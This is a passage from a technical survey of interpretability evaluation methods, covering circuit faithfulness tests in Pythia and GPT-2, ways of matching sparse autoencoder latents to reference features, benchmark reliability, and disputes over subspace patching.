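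To measure how much this matters in practice, the researchers used a copying task and five models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with random tokens. All the tokens in a prompt come from the same band of frequency in the training data, so the researchers could vary how common the tokens were without changing the task. They used four bands and a control condition that sampled tokens by their frequency. Running ACDC on three independent sets of prompts for each of the five models and five conditions gave 75 circuits.

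The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385 over edges, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366. Band made a small but statistically reliable difference in every model. Low-frequency circuits were larger in the four bigger models, which may mean that the models process rare tokens by a different mechanism.

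The researchers measured how source-level evaluation affects the "universal core", the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference ranged from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the core contains on average only 27% of a circuit's edges. But across the five models it reaches 48% to 91% of the circuit's nodes, and source-level evaluation restores all of those nodes' outgoing edges.

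The 85-point figure therefore applies to a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits had edge-level accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to them. But in the largest model, the core scored about 0.97 at source level, higher than the full circuit's 0.88 at edge level, so a researcher who used only source-level evaluation could not tell that most of the circuit was missing.

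### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Low overlap between two edge lists matters less if either circuit can perform the other's task. The researchers tested this by running each circuit on prompts from the other bands. Accuracy was generally high, but low-frequency circuits did better on high-frequency prompts than the reverse. The gap was largest in the biggest model, at 92.1% against 71.7%. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of the edges in the high-frequency ones.

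They also added each band's specific edges to the universal core and measured transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition)

A value of 1 means that the edges help as much on the other bands as on their own. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the edges added 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges added about one point.

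It is unclear which edges this test added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that they contribute almost nothing beyond the edges shared by at least three conditions. Yet in all five models, the gains in the transfer test match the whole difference between the core and the full circuits to two decimal places. The test may instead have added every edge in a band's circuit that is not in the core. Many of those edges also appear in other bands' circuits, which would make high transfer less surprising.

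Other results support the conclusion without relying on this test. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Circuits from different sets of prompts within one band also worked equally well on each other's prompts, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band or different bands.

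A positive control checked whether these tests could detect circuits that are not interchangeable. It used ten small transformers trained on a task where the first token of the prompt determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it uses only the query token to look up the answer in a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged only copying, and removing the MLPs in the same layers damaged only the memorised rule, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

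The researchers then ran their full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

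The researchers also extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency across the three bands they could match for word length ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Only one model showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 points) for circuits tested on their own band. They did not repeat the source-level comparison, so the evidence for inflation comes only from the copying task.

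The study has several other limits, most of which the paper states:

- It covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts. Most of its circuits come from ACDC, although a check with EAP-IG on the copying task also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band.
- Depending on the model, the transfer test can reliably detect only advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 points or more.
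- The circuits do not distinguish token positions, so two bands that use the same edge at different positions will seem more interchangeable than they are.
- The analysis does not look for differences between features inside a head or MLP.
- The positive control uses small models built for the purpose. It does not show that the procedure would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model, or that it would recover particular edges planted there.

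The paper recommends edge-level evaluation as the main measure, with source-level results as an upper bound. That is sensible for accuracy on this task, but source-level results are not an upper bound for every measure. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit by its edges but obtained their score of 87% by replacing nodes. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the circuit's median score rose to well over 100%, because removing the extra edges made the circuit favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Unselected edges can evidently reduce support for an answer as well as increase it, so source-level evaluation may understate a circuit's effect as well as overstate it. In both cases, the test no longer measures the circuit that the researchers described.

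### Counting size across different units

Comparisons of faithfulness usually take size into account, because a larger circuit can more easily reproduce the model. But ten heads, 500 edges and 10,000 neurons have no obvious common measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, convert all of them into edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges. A neuron, by which they mean one coordinate of any hidden vector, counts as an equal fraction of its component's outgoing edges. The size of a circuit C is then

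|C| = Σ_(u,v) in C |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges, N_u is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the model turns this into a percentage.

In the small model, the node circuit of a and c has size 4 out of 8 (50%), and the path a→c→output has size 2 (25%). A circuit with half the neurons of a and half the neurons of c also has size 2, but it is a very different claim about the model.

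Under this count, an early node adds many more edges to a circuit than a late one. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges if each later head's query, key and value inputs count separately, while a last-layer head has two. Those 409 edges are about 1.3% of the model's total. Mueller and colleagues test circuits at ten sizes, starting with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the edges, so a node-based method could not include a first-layer head at any of those four.

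They then measure how far faithfulness is from 1 across all ten sizes, so zero is the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03, the same technique applied to nodes scored 0.36, and random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues suggest that node-based circuits do badly because each node adds so many edges. If so, the result is useful to someone who wants the sparsest circuit, but it is weaker evidence that node-based methods pick the wrong components.

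Another comparison used a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is expected by chance. EAP scored 0.73 and its node version 0.30. This measure doesn't depend on circuit size, but node scores still have to be converted into a ranking of edges. That conversion is unlikely to be the only cause of low scores, since a method that directly measured the effect of replacing each edge scored 0.28.

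Geng and colleagues, more cautiously, compare circuits only when both contain the same number of the same kind of unit, and note that a head in one task and an edge in another are not interchangeable. They therefore do not have to choose a conversion rate between units, but they also cannot say whether a node-based circuit is simpler than an edge-based one.

### Why a compiled model's edges depend on the ablation

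Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that these problems persist even in compiled models, where researchers know exactly what every component does. They examined two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. One performs the same calculation as the frac_prevs program described earlier, with an attention head that averages the markers that an MLP computes.

Conmy and colleagues' reference included an edge from the input directly to this head. The head uses only the position of each token from that edge, and positions are the same for every prompt of a given length. The model therefore still works if a researcher replaces the edge's activation with one from another prompt of the same length, but it fails if they replace the activation with zeros, which removes the position information. As a result, the edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling,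 even though the weights, the program and the list of components are the same.

Conmy and colleagues used the edges needed under zero ablation as their reference, but all three methods they tested used resampling or an approximation to it. None fully recovered the reference. Miller and colleagues changed the two node-based methods to score edges directly, and replaced the reference with the edges needed under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly in both models. The mismatch between the reference and the methods therefore caused at least some of the original errors.

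Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit is undefined until researchers specify how they will remove everything outside it. In this example, researchers have to decide whether working out each token's position is part of the task.

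## Matching dictionary latents to reference features

If latents are merged into heads, the score measures only whether they are in the right location. One head can carry several features, so researchers also need to compare each latent in a circuit with a reference feature. This is a known property or direction that the latent is supposed to capture, and it can come from a synthetic model, human labels or a second dictionary. The comparison is difficult because a dictionary often divides the same information differently from the reference.

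### Splitting and absorption

In splitting, several latents each cover part of one reference feature. For example, if the feature is "this token is a number", a dictionary might have one latent for years, one for prices and one for all other numbers. Each latent fires only on numbers, but not on all of them.

In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. If the reference contains both "animal" and "dog", the animal feature should be active on every dog. But *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) explains that pressure towards sparsity can lead an autoencoder to learn "animal-except-dog" and "dog" instead. A researcher could easily miss the exception, because the examples that activate the general latent are still all animals.

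This happens because many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their activations. Suppose that on a dog token both features have strength 1 and point in perpendicular directions. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, about 1.41. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealised model like this one, the absorbed arrangement always has a lower loss than the separate one.

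### Measures of similarity

Before matching anything, researchers have to decide what makes a latent similar to a feature. Write h_j(x) for the activation of latent j on input x, and d_j for its direction, scaled to length 1. Suvorikova and colleagues compare three measures:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions, ⟨d_j, d_k⟩.
- Activation similarity measures how far the two are active on the same inputs: ρ(j,k) = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²]).
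- Causal similarity applies the same kind of formula to the changes in the model's output when a researcher removes each latent's contribution.

These measures can disagree completely. The latents for years and prices might point in the same direction but never fire together, which gives a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, and the reverse is also possible. Two latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects on the output if the component they share doesn't affect the rest of the model. A matching score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which measure it uses.

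### Four ways to match a split feature

The number example can show how each matching scheme handles a split feature. The energy of a latent is its average squared activation, E[h²]. Suppose the latent for years has 50% of the feature's energy, the one for prices 30% and the one for other numbers 20%. The latents never fire together, all point in the feature's direction, and have the feature's full strength when they fire. The activation similarity between the feature and each latent is then the square root of that latent's share, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45.

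Some schemes use the F1 score instead, which treats the latent as a detector of the feature:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here precision P is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. If the feature always has the same strength, the energy shares are also shares of its occurrences. Each latent then has perfect precision, and the F1 scores are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.33.

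**Best match for each latent.** Every latent goes to the feature it most resembles:

i*(j) = argmax_i s(j,i)

where s is the chosen similarity. All three latents go to the number feature, with an average F1 of 0.49. The scheme places no limit on how many latents choose the same feature, so a dictionary full of duplicates could score well. Searching in the other direction, for the best latent for each feature, finds the latent for years and ignores the other two.

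**One-to-one assignment.** Each latent and each feature can appear in only one pair, and the aim is to maximise the total similarity:

maximise Σ s(j, i) over the matched pairs (j, i)

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.8 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.7 and 0.1. Taking the strongest pair first matches A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.5. With the split feature, it would normally pair the number feature with the latent for years, at a similarity of 0.71. The other two latents are left unpaired or are paired with features they do not represent, even though the dictionary has lost no information about numbers.

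**Many-to-one matching.** A group of latents can jointly match one feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, build these groups with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

1. Record each latent as on or off for every input, and list the inputs on which the feature is present.
2. Choose the latent that best matches the list, using a version of F1 that can give more weight to precision.
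3. Add it to the group, which counts as on whenever any of its latents is on.
4. Remove the inputs that this latent covers from the list.
5. Repeat until a new latent no longer improves the group's F1 or the group reaches its maximum size.

The latent for years alone gives an F1 of 0.67. Adding the latent for prices raises it to 0.89, and adding the third raises it to 1.0.

FBMP can only repair splits of this kind, where the latents cover different inputs. Klotz and colleagues motivate FBMP with a "striped belly" feature, which a dictionary might represent with one latent for stripes and one for bellies. But a group that is on whenever either latent is on would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Recovering the "striped belly" feature would require both latents to be on at once.

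**Optimal transport.** This scheme divides the energy of each feature among the latents. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare two dictionaries, but a reference with known activations can take the place of one of them. They first scale the energies on each side to sum to 1, giving a_j for feature j and b_k for latent k. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers P_jk, the energy that goes from j to k. Its rows must sum to a_j and its columns to b_k. The chosen plan minimises

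Σ c_jk P_jk + ε KL(P ‖ a⊗b), with c_jk = 2(1 − ρ(j,k))

The cost c is 0 for identical activation patterns and 2 for latents that never fire together. The second term spreads the energy out slightly, which makes the plan unique and easier to compute. The fraction of feature j assigned to latent k is P_jk / a_j, so the number feature's energy is split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among its three latents.

| Scheme | What happens to the number feature | Result |
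|---|---|---|
| Best match for each latent | All three latents choose it | Average F1 of 0.49 |
| One-to-one | It keeps only the latent for years | Similarity of 0.71 |
| Many-to-one | All three latents form its group | F1 of 1.0 |
| Transport | It divides its energy among all three | Fractions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |

### How much credit transport gives

The fractions look like an exact description of the split, but in this isolated example they follow from the energies alone. If the only available latents were three unrelated ones with the same energies, the plan would have to be the same. The evidence for a match comes from the costs, so Suvorikova and colleagues also define the fraction of a feature's energy that goes to partners with a cost of at most some threshold δ:

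ι_δ(j) = (1/a_j) Σ P_jk, summed over the latents k with c_jk ≤ δ

The costs of the three latents are about 0.59, 0.90 and 1.11. With a threshold of 0.6, the number feature gets half credit, because only the latent for years passes. A threshold of 1.0 raises the credit to 0.8. Full credit requires a threshold of about 1.11, which accepts any latent with an activation similarity of at least 0.45.

That threshold is loose enough to admit poor matches. For latents that are simply on or off, activation similarity equals √(precision × recall). The latent for the remaining 20% of numbers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives a similarity of about 0.45. A latent that fires as often as the number feature, but on numbers only 45% of the time, has the same similarity. A threshold on this cost therefore cannot separate a clean fragment of the feature from a latent that is wrong more often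 than right. The problem gets worse as the pieces get smaller. A feature split evenly over ten latents would need a threshold of 1.37, and one split over 100 latents would need 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A researcher could avoid this by summing the group's activations before comparing them with the feature, since the sum matches a cleanly split feature exactly.

The splitting result also depends on strong assumptions. The pieces must not overlap, must together cover the whole feature, and must share its direction and strength. The result assumes that nothing else competes for the energy, whereas in a full dictionary all the latents compete with one another.

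Real pairs of latents match less neatly. Suvorikova and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. Reporting only the larger figure would make the two latents seem nearly the same.

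Across pairs of these autoencoders, the average cost was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families, so a threshold of 1.11 would accept an average pairing of two separately trained dictionaries. But part of this cost comes from the spreading term, which makes the cost nonzero even when a dictionary is compared with itself.

Weighting by energy also reduces the influence of latents that fire rarely or weakly, although one of these could be decisive for a particular task. Weak latents evidently match worst between dictionaries. In larger dictionaries for three models, the lowest-energy latents held about 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost, while the strongest latents held about half of the energy and accounted for 16–29%.

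### What transport does with absorption

In an example of absorption, the reference has separate features for "animal" and "dog", and the dictionary has latents for "animal-except-dog" and "dog". If 36% of the animal feature's energy falls on dogs, the animal feature has an activation similarity of 0.8 with the animal-except-dog latent and 0.6 with the dog latent. The dog feature has a similarity of 0 with the animal-except-dog latent and 1 with the dog latent.

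Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the optimal plan assigns 64% of the animal feature's energy to the general latent and 36% to the dog latent. It assigns all of the dog feature's energy to the dog latent. The fraction of the general feature's energy assigned to the specific latent therefore equals the fraction absorbed.

The proof requires that

- the dog feature is active only when the animal feature is;
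- their strengths are proportional wherever both are active;
- their directions are perpendicular;
- the problem contains only these two features and two latents;
- the cost comes from activation similarity, and the spreading term shrinks towards zero.

The choice of cost matters, as a counterexample shows. The animal feature raises an output and the dog feature lowers it, but on dogs the animal feature is twice as strong. The absorbed latent therefore raises the output on net, while the dog feature alone lowers it. When the cost is based on causal similarity and 36% of the animal feature's energy still falls on dogs, the minimum-cost plan sends all of the dog feature's energy to the general latent and 45% of the animal feature's energy to the dog latent. Neither figure corresponds to the amount absorbed.

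Other schemes can hide absorption. One-to-one matching by activation similarity scores the dog latent as a perfect match because it fires exactly when the dog feature does, although its direction also contains "animal". If the two features are equally strong on dogs, the cosine between the latent's decoder direction and the dog feature's direction is only 0.71. FBMP matches the dog feature to the dog latent and the animal feature to both latents, giving both features an F1 of 1.0. These scores are reasonable for testing whether the information is present, but misleading for someone who plans to remove "animal" by switching off one latent.

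### Scores on synthetic features

Synthetic data offers the clearest test of these schemes, because researchers know every feature and when it is active. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, about 34 at a time, plus a constant. Some features fire far more often than others, and some tend to fire together. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Absorption tends to occur when features are nested this way.

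The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models are probably also smaller than the number of features. Two scores measure recovery:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features by the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute cosines between their directions.
- The F1 score sends each latent to the feature with the closest direction, compares when the two fire, and averages over latents.

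With L latents and N features, the first is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |⟨w_j, d_i⟩|

where w_j is the direction of latent j, d_i is that of feature i, and the sum runs over the matched pairs.

Both scores penalise splitting. If three latents share one feature in the proportions used above, MCC pairs one of them with that feature, at a cosine of 1, and must pair the other two with different features. A feature's nearest neighbour in this benchmark has an average cosine of about 0.15, so the three latents would average roughly 0.43. Their average F1 would be 0.49.

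Neither score penalises a dictionary for the features it leaves out, so one that perfectly captured 4,096 features and missed the other 12,288 would get full marks on both. F1 also does not penalise duplicates, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, the number of different features chosen divided by the number of latents. For the three latents in the example, uniqueness is one third.

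Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five kinds of autoencoder, and none recovered the true features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller nested parts of the dictionary, had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations better but did not learn the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that latents match the reference.

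Plascencia's experiment shows the same thing under a much stricter standard. It used 256 features in 64 dimensions and counted a dictionary as a recovery only if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. None of 200 autoencoders passed, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible feature matches reached the threshold. The median best cosine for a feature ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the settings, a difference that an all-or-nothing score does not record. The experiment used an early type of autoencoder, so the result may not extend to current ones.

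### Whether common benchmark scores track recovery

Language models have no list of true features, so researchers usually rely on indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether the scores in SAEBench, a widely used suite, track MCC and F1 when the true features are known. The test used 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. It also included three deliberately damaged versions and a perfect dictionary for comparison. Three kinds of score could be tested this way:

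- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept that can use only a few latents. A later version, sae-probes, covers 113 datasets instead of five.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased classifier, removes the N latents most associated with the bias and measures how much of it disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most to the classifier for one class, and checks that the classifiers for other classes are less affected.

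SCR became negatively correlated with true recovery when N was large, so worse dictionaries tended to score higher. In separate tests on the language model Gemma-2-2b, SCR and TPP scores computed by removing 500 latents fell during training. Both metrics also ranked dictionaries inconsistently at small and large N. Repeated runs on the same autoencoder gave a standard deviation of 23% of the mean for TPP with 50 latents, compared with 0.2% for sae-probes. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the scores, but even sae-probes did not reliably separate variants of the same type of autoencoder.

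The synthetic tests also included concepts that combine several features. Chanin gives the example of "is letter L", which might really be "is capital L or lowercase L", so even a perfect dictionary could need two latents for one human concept. A one-to-one score would count this as a failure of the dictionary, although the mismatch comes from how people stated the reference.

### Human-labelled concepts

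Klotz and colleagues tested one-to-one and many-to-one matching on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using two datasets in which people had already labelled the concepts. One has 312 bird attributes, such as breast colour, and the other has 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained four types of autoencoder on the models' outputs, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. Their one-to-one rule matches each concept to its best latent and allows two concepts to share a latent, so it is less strict than Hungarian matching.

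Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than the best single latent. The way of choosing the group was also important. A simpler method takes the k latents with the highest individual F1 scores, without checking whether they cover the same images. For a Matryoshka autoencoder on everyday objects, with groups of ten, the scores were:

| Dictionary size | Ten best latents taken individually | FBMP, up to ten latents |
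|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Klotz and colleagues report these scores as gains in F1 over an untrained autoencoder. FBMP's advantage comes partly from stopping early. In a test on birds that allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, FBMP used five or fewer for half of the attributes.

A good match with the labels can still be a coincidence of what appears together in photographs. For the concept "sports ball", the four images that most activated the best latent all showed tennis, and one of them contained no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one concept, for example by giving the same bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street. They then checked whether the matched group switched on or off as it should. The score is

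(average change for added concepts) − (average change for removed concepts)

where a group's change is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise.

Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. Trained autoencoders that matched the labels better did not always respond better to edits. On bird images, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active, matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents. Their response to edited images peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders for everyday objects, the many-to-one score had almost no correlation with the response to edits.

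Klotz and colleagues also counted how often groups responded to concepts that had not changed, which happened in 12% of cases for everyday objects and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but 21% is a substantial error rate for a group that is supposed to detect one attribute. Faulty edits may explain some of the bird errors, since they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs still contained errors after checking.

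### Judging latents by what they control

All of these schemes require a latent or group to resemble a particular feature. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead tests whether a dictionary gives the same control over the model as one built with knowledge of the task, using the IOI name-completion task in GPT-2 small.

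They describe each prompt by three attributes: the name the model should give (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximate the output of a head on prompt p as

a(p) ≈ E[a] + u_IO(p) + u_S(p) + u_Pos(p)

where E[a] is the average output and each u is the vector for one value of an attribute. To find the vector for IO = Mary, they average the output over all prompts where Mary is the right answer and subtract the overall average:

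u_IO=Mary = E[a | IO = Mary] − E[a]

These vectors form a supervised dictionary. To change the answer from Mary to John inside the model, a researcher can subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for John. Makelov and colleagues apply this dictionary to groups of heads with a shared role in the IOI circuit, and use its performance as the standard for sparse autoencoders. They run three kinds of test:

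- Approximation tests replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much of the logit difference between the two names remains. They also do the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping only the average and whatever the dictionary missed. If the reconstruction contains what the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average.
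- Control tests change an attribute by editing a small number of latents, without regard to what those latents seem to mean.
- Interpretation tests label latents by F1 against the known attributes, then check whether editing the latents with the relevant label has the expected effect.

A split feature can pass the control test if editing its pieces together changes the attribute. A dictionary that uses a different set of features altogether may also pass. Makelov and colleagues found that newer types of autoencoder were competitive with the supervised dictionary, and some of those trained only on IOI prompts could edit attributes about as effectively. They also saw autoencoders split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, so a one-to-one score might have rated these dictionaries much lower.

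The approach still depends on a reference because someone has to choose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from the published IOI circuit. They found that the choice strongly affected how well the dictionary approximated the activations, and that the alternatives they tried were no better. Each new task requires similar work, and for many behaviours nobody knows the relevant attributes.

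### Generous grouping

The main objection to many-to-one matching is that almost any dictionary can match almost any reference if researchers have enough freedom to group latents. For example, if a test has 1,000 inputs and the dictionary has one latent for each, a researcher could get an F1 of 1.0 for any concept, even a random labelling, by grouping the latents for the inputs that have the concept's label. The control test has a similar weakness. A researcher who may edit every latent can replace nearly the whole activation with one from another prompt, so any dictionary with good reconstruction will pass.

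Klotz and colleagues found that the matching score of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as its dictionary grew, only because there were more latents to choose from. But requiring one latent per feature penalizes dictionaries that have lost no information.

A limit on group size prevents the most extreme cases. Klotz and colleagues recommend three latents because their scores improved little beyond that, and they consider groups of more than ten hard to interpret. Reporting results at several sizes shows how much the score depends on grouping. Subtracting the score that an untrained dictionary of the same size gets under the same matching rule removes the advantage of having more latents to choose from.

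Choosing groups on one set of inputs and scoring them on another would reveal the flaw in a dictionary with one latent per input, because its latents would provide no information about new inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues require this separation, or a choice made in advance, for their confidence intervals on transported fractions. Transport also limits reuse because it can assign a latent's energy only once, whereas FBMP can put the same latent in many concepts' groups. Sharing is sometimes legitimate, as when "yellow head" and "yellow throat" both use a latent for yellow, so it is better to report how often it happens than to forbid it.

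None of these checks rules out a group of latents that merely fires alongside the right feature. To rule that out, researchers have to settle on the groups first, then either change the feature in the input or edit the latents and observe the output.

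## Scoring overlap between subspaces

Matching dictionary latents one at a time, or in small groups, works for features that the dictionary has captured. But a variable may occupy a few directions spread across many neurons or heads, and a list of those neurons or heads can then contain the variable without isolating it. If a variable lies along one direction with equal weight on 100 neurons, replacing one neuron barely changes the variable, while replacing all 100 also replaces everything else they carry.

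Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for this variable with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace where swapping activations between two prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer in about 70% of swaps. A direction confined to any one head of that layer gave it in 0%, and the two most important heads together gave it in less than 20%. But this measure counts only swaps that change the answer, so a head that scores 0% may still carry part of the signal.

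### Coverage and purity

Let R be the reference subspace and S the recovered one, both in the same activation space. The projection matrix P_R maps any vector to the nearest point in R, and P_S does the same for S. Two scores follow:

coverage = trace(P_R P_S) / dim(R)

purity = trace(P_R P_S) / dim(S)

To compute the trace, a researcher can take perpendicular unit vectors that span S, project each onto R and add the squared lengths of the projections. Coverage corresponds to recall and purity to precision. If each subspace is the span of a set of whole neurons, the trace is the number of neurons they share, and coverage and purity are exactly recall and precision. If each subspace is a single direction, both scores equal the squared cosine of the angle between them.

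Suppose the reference subspace is R = span(e1, e2) and the recovered subspace is S = span((e1 + e3)/√2), where e1, e2 and e3 are perpendicular unit vectors. Projecting S's unit basis vector onto R gives e1/√2, which has squared length 0.5. Dividing by the dimension of R gives a coverage of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and dividing by the dimension of S gives a purity of 0.5/1 = 0.5. Measured by squared length, the method found half of one of the two reference directions, and half of what it returned lies outside the reference.

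A whole head fully covers any variable that lies inside its output. In GPT-2 small, a head's output has 64 dimensions, so if the variable occupies two of them, coverage is 1 and purity is 2/64, or about 0.03. For the direction that runs across 100 neurons, a method that returns k of those neurons has a coverage of k/100 and a purity of 0.01, so returning more of them raises coverage but does not change purity.

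The scores also depend on the scale of each coordinate. In the example with e1, e2 and e3, halving the third coordinate and doubling every weight that multiplies it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But S would become the span of e1 + e3/2, and its purity would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Why overlap and causal effect can disagree

Coverage gives equal weight to every direction in R, although the model may use some far more than others. A method that returns only e1 gets a coverage of 0.5 even if e1 accounts for nearly all of the variable's effect on behaviour.

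A toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the disagreement can be complete. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces the activation h with

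h + ((h' − h) · v) v

where h' is the activation from another input. Suppose the network runs on 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5. Patching along h3 gives (1, 0, 5), for an output of 5. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is perpendicular to h3 and so has a coverage and purity of 0. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

The second patch works by combining two directions. The value of h1 differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The output depends on h2, which never varies. Patching along their sum uses the difference in h1 to push h2 to a value it never takes in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant, and regard the apparent success of such a patch as an interpretability illusion.

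### The dispute over subspace patching

MLP layers can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps a 3,072-dimensional hidden vector to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position variable in the layer 8 MLP, which the published IOI analysis had found unimportant. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. Their main measure is the percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A drop above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

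| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

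The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly improves the model's performance. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Every part of the residual stream affects at least one later component, so for this direction "disconnected" means the part that has no effect on the queries of three name mover heads.

Makelov and colleagues also calculated the direction in the residual stream that most shifts these heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine with the DAS direction is 0.78, so coverage and purity are both about 0.61. The calculated direction also works, with a fall of 111.5%. Two directions can therefore both describe the same variable well even when their overlap is well below 1.

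Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and describe these results as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the test would rule out even h3, the obviously correct direction in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of h3 leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the patch retains 20% of its effect.

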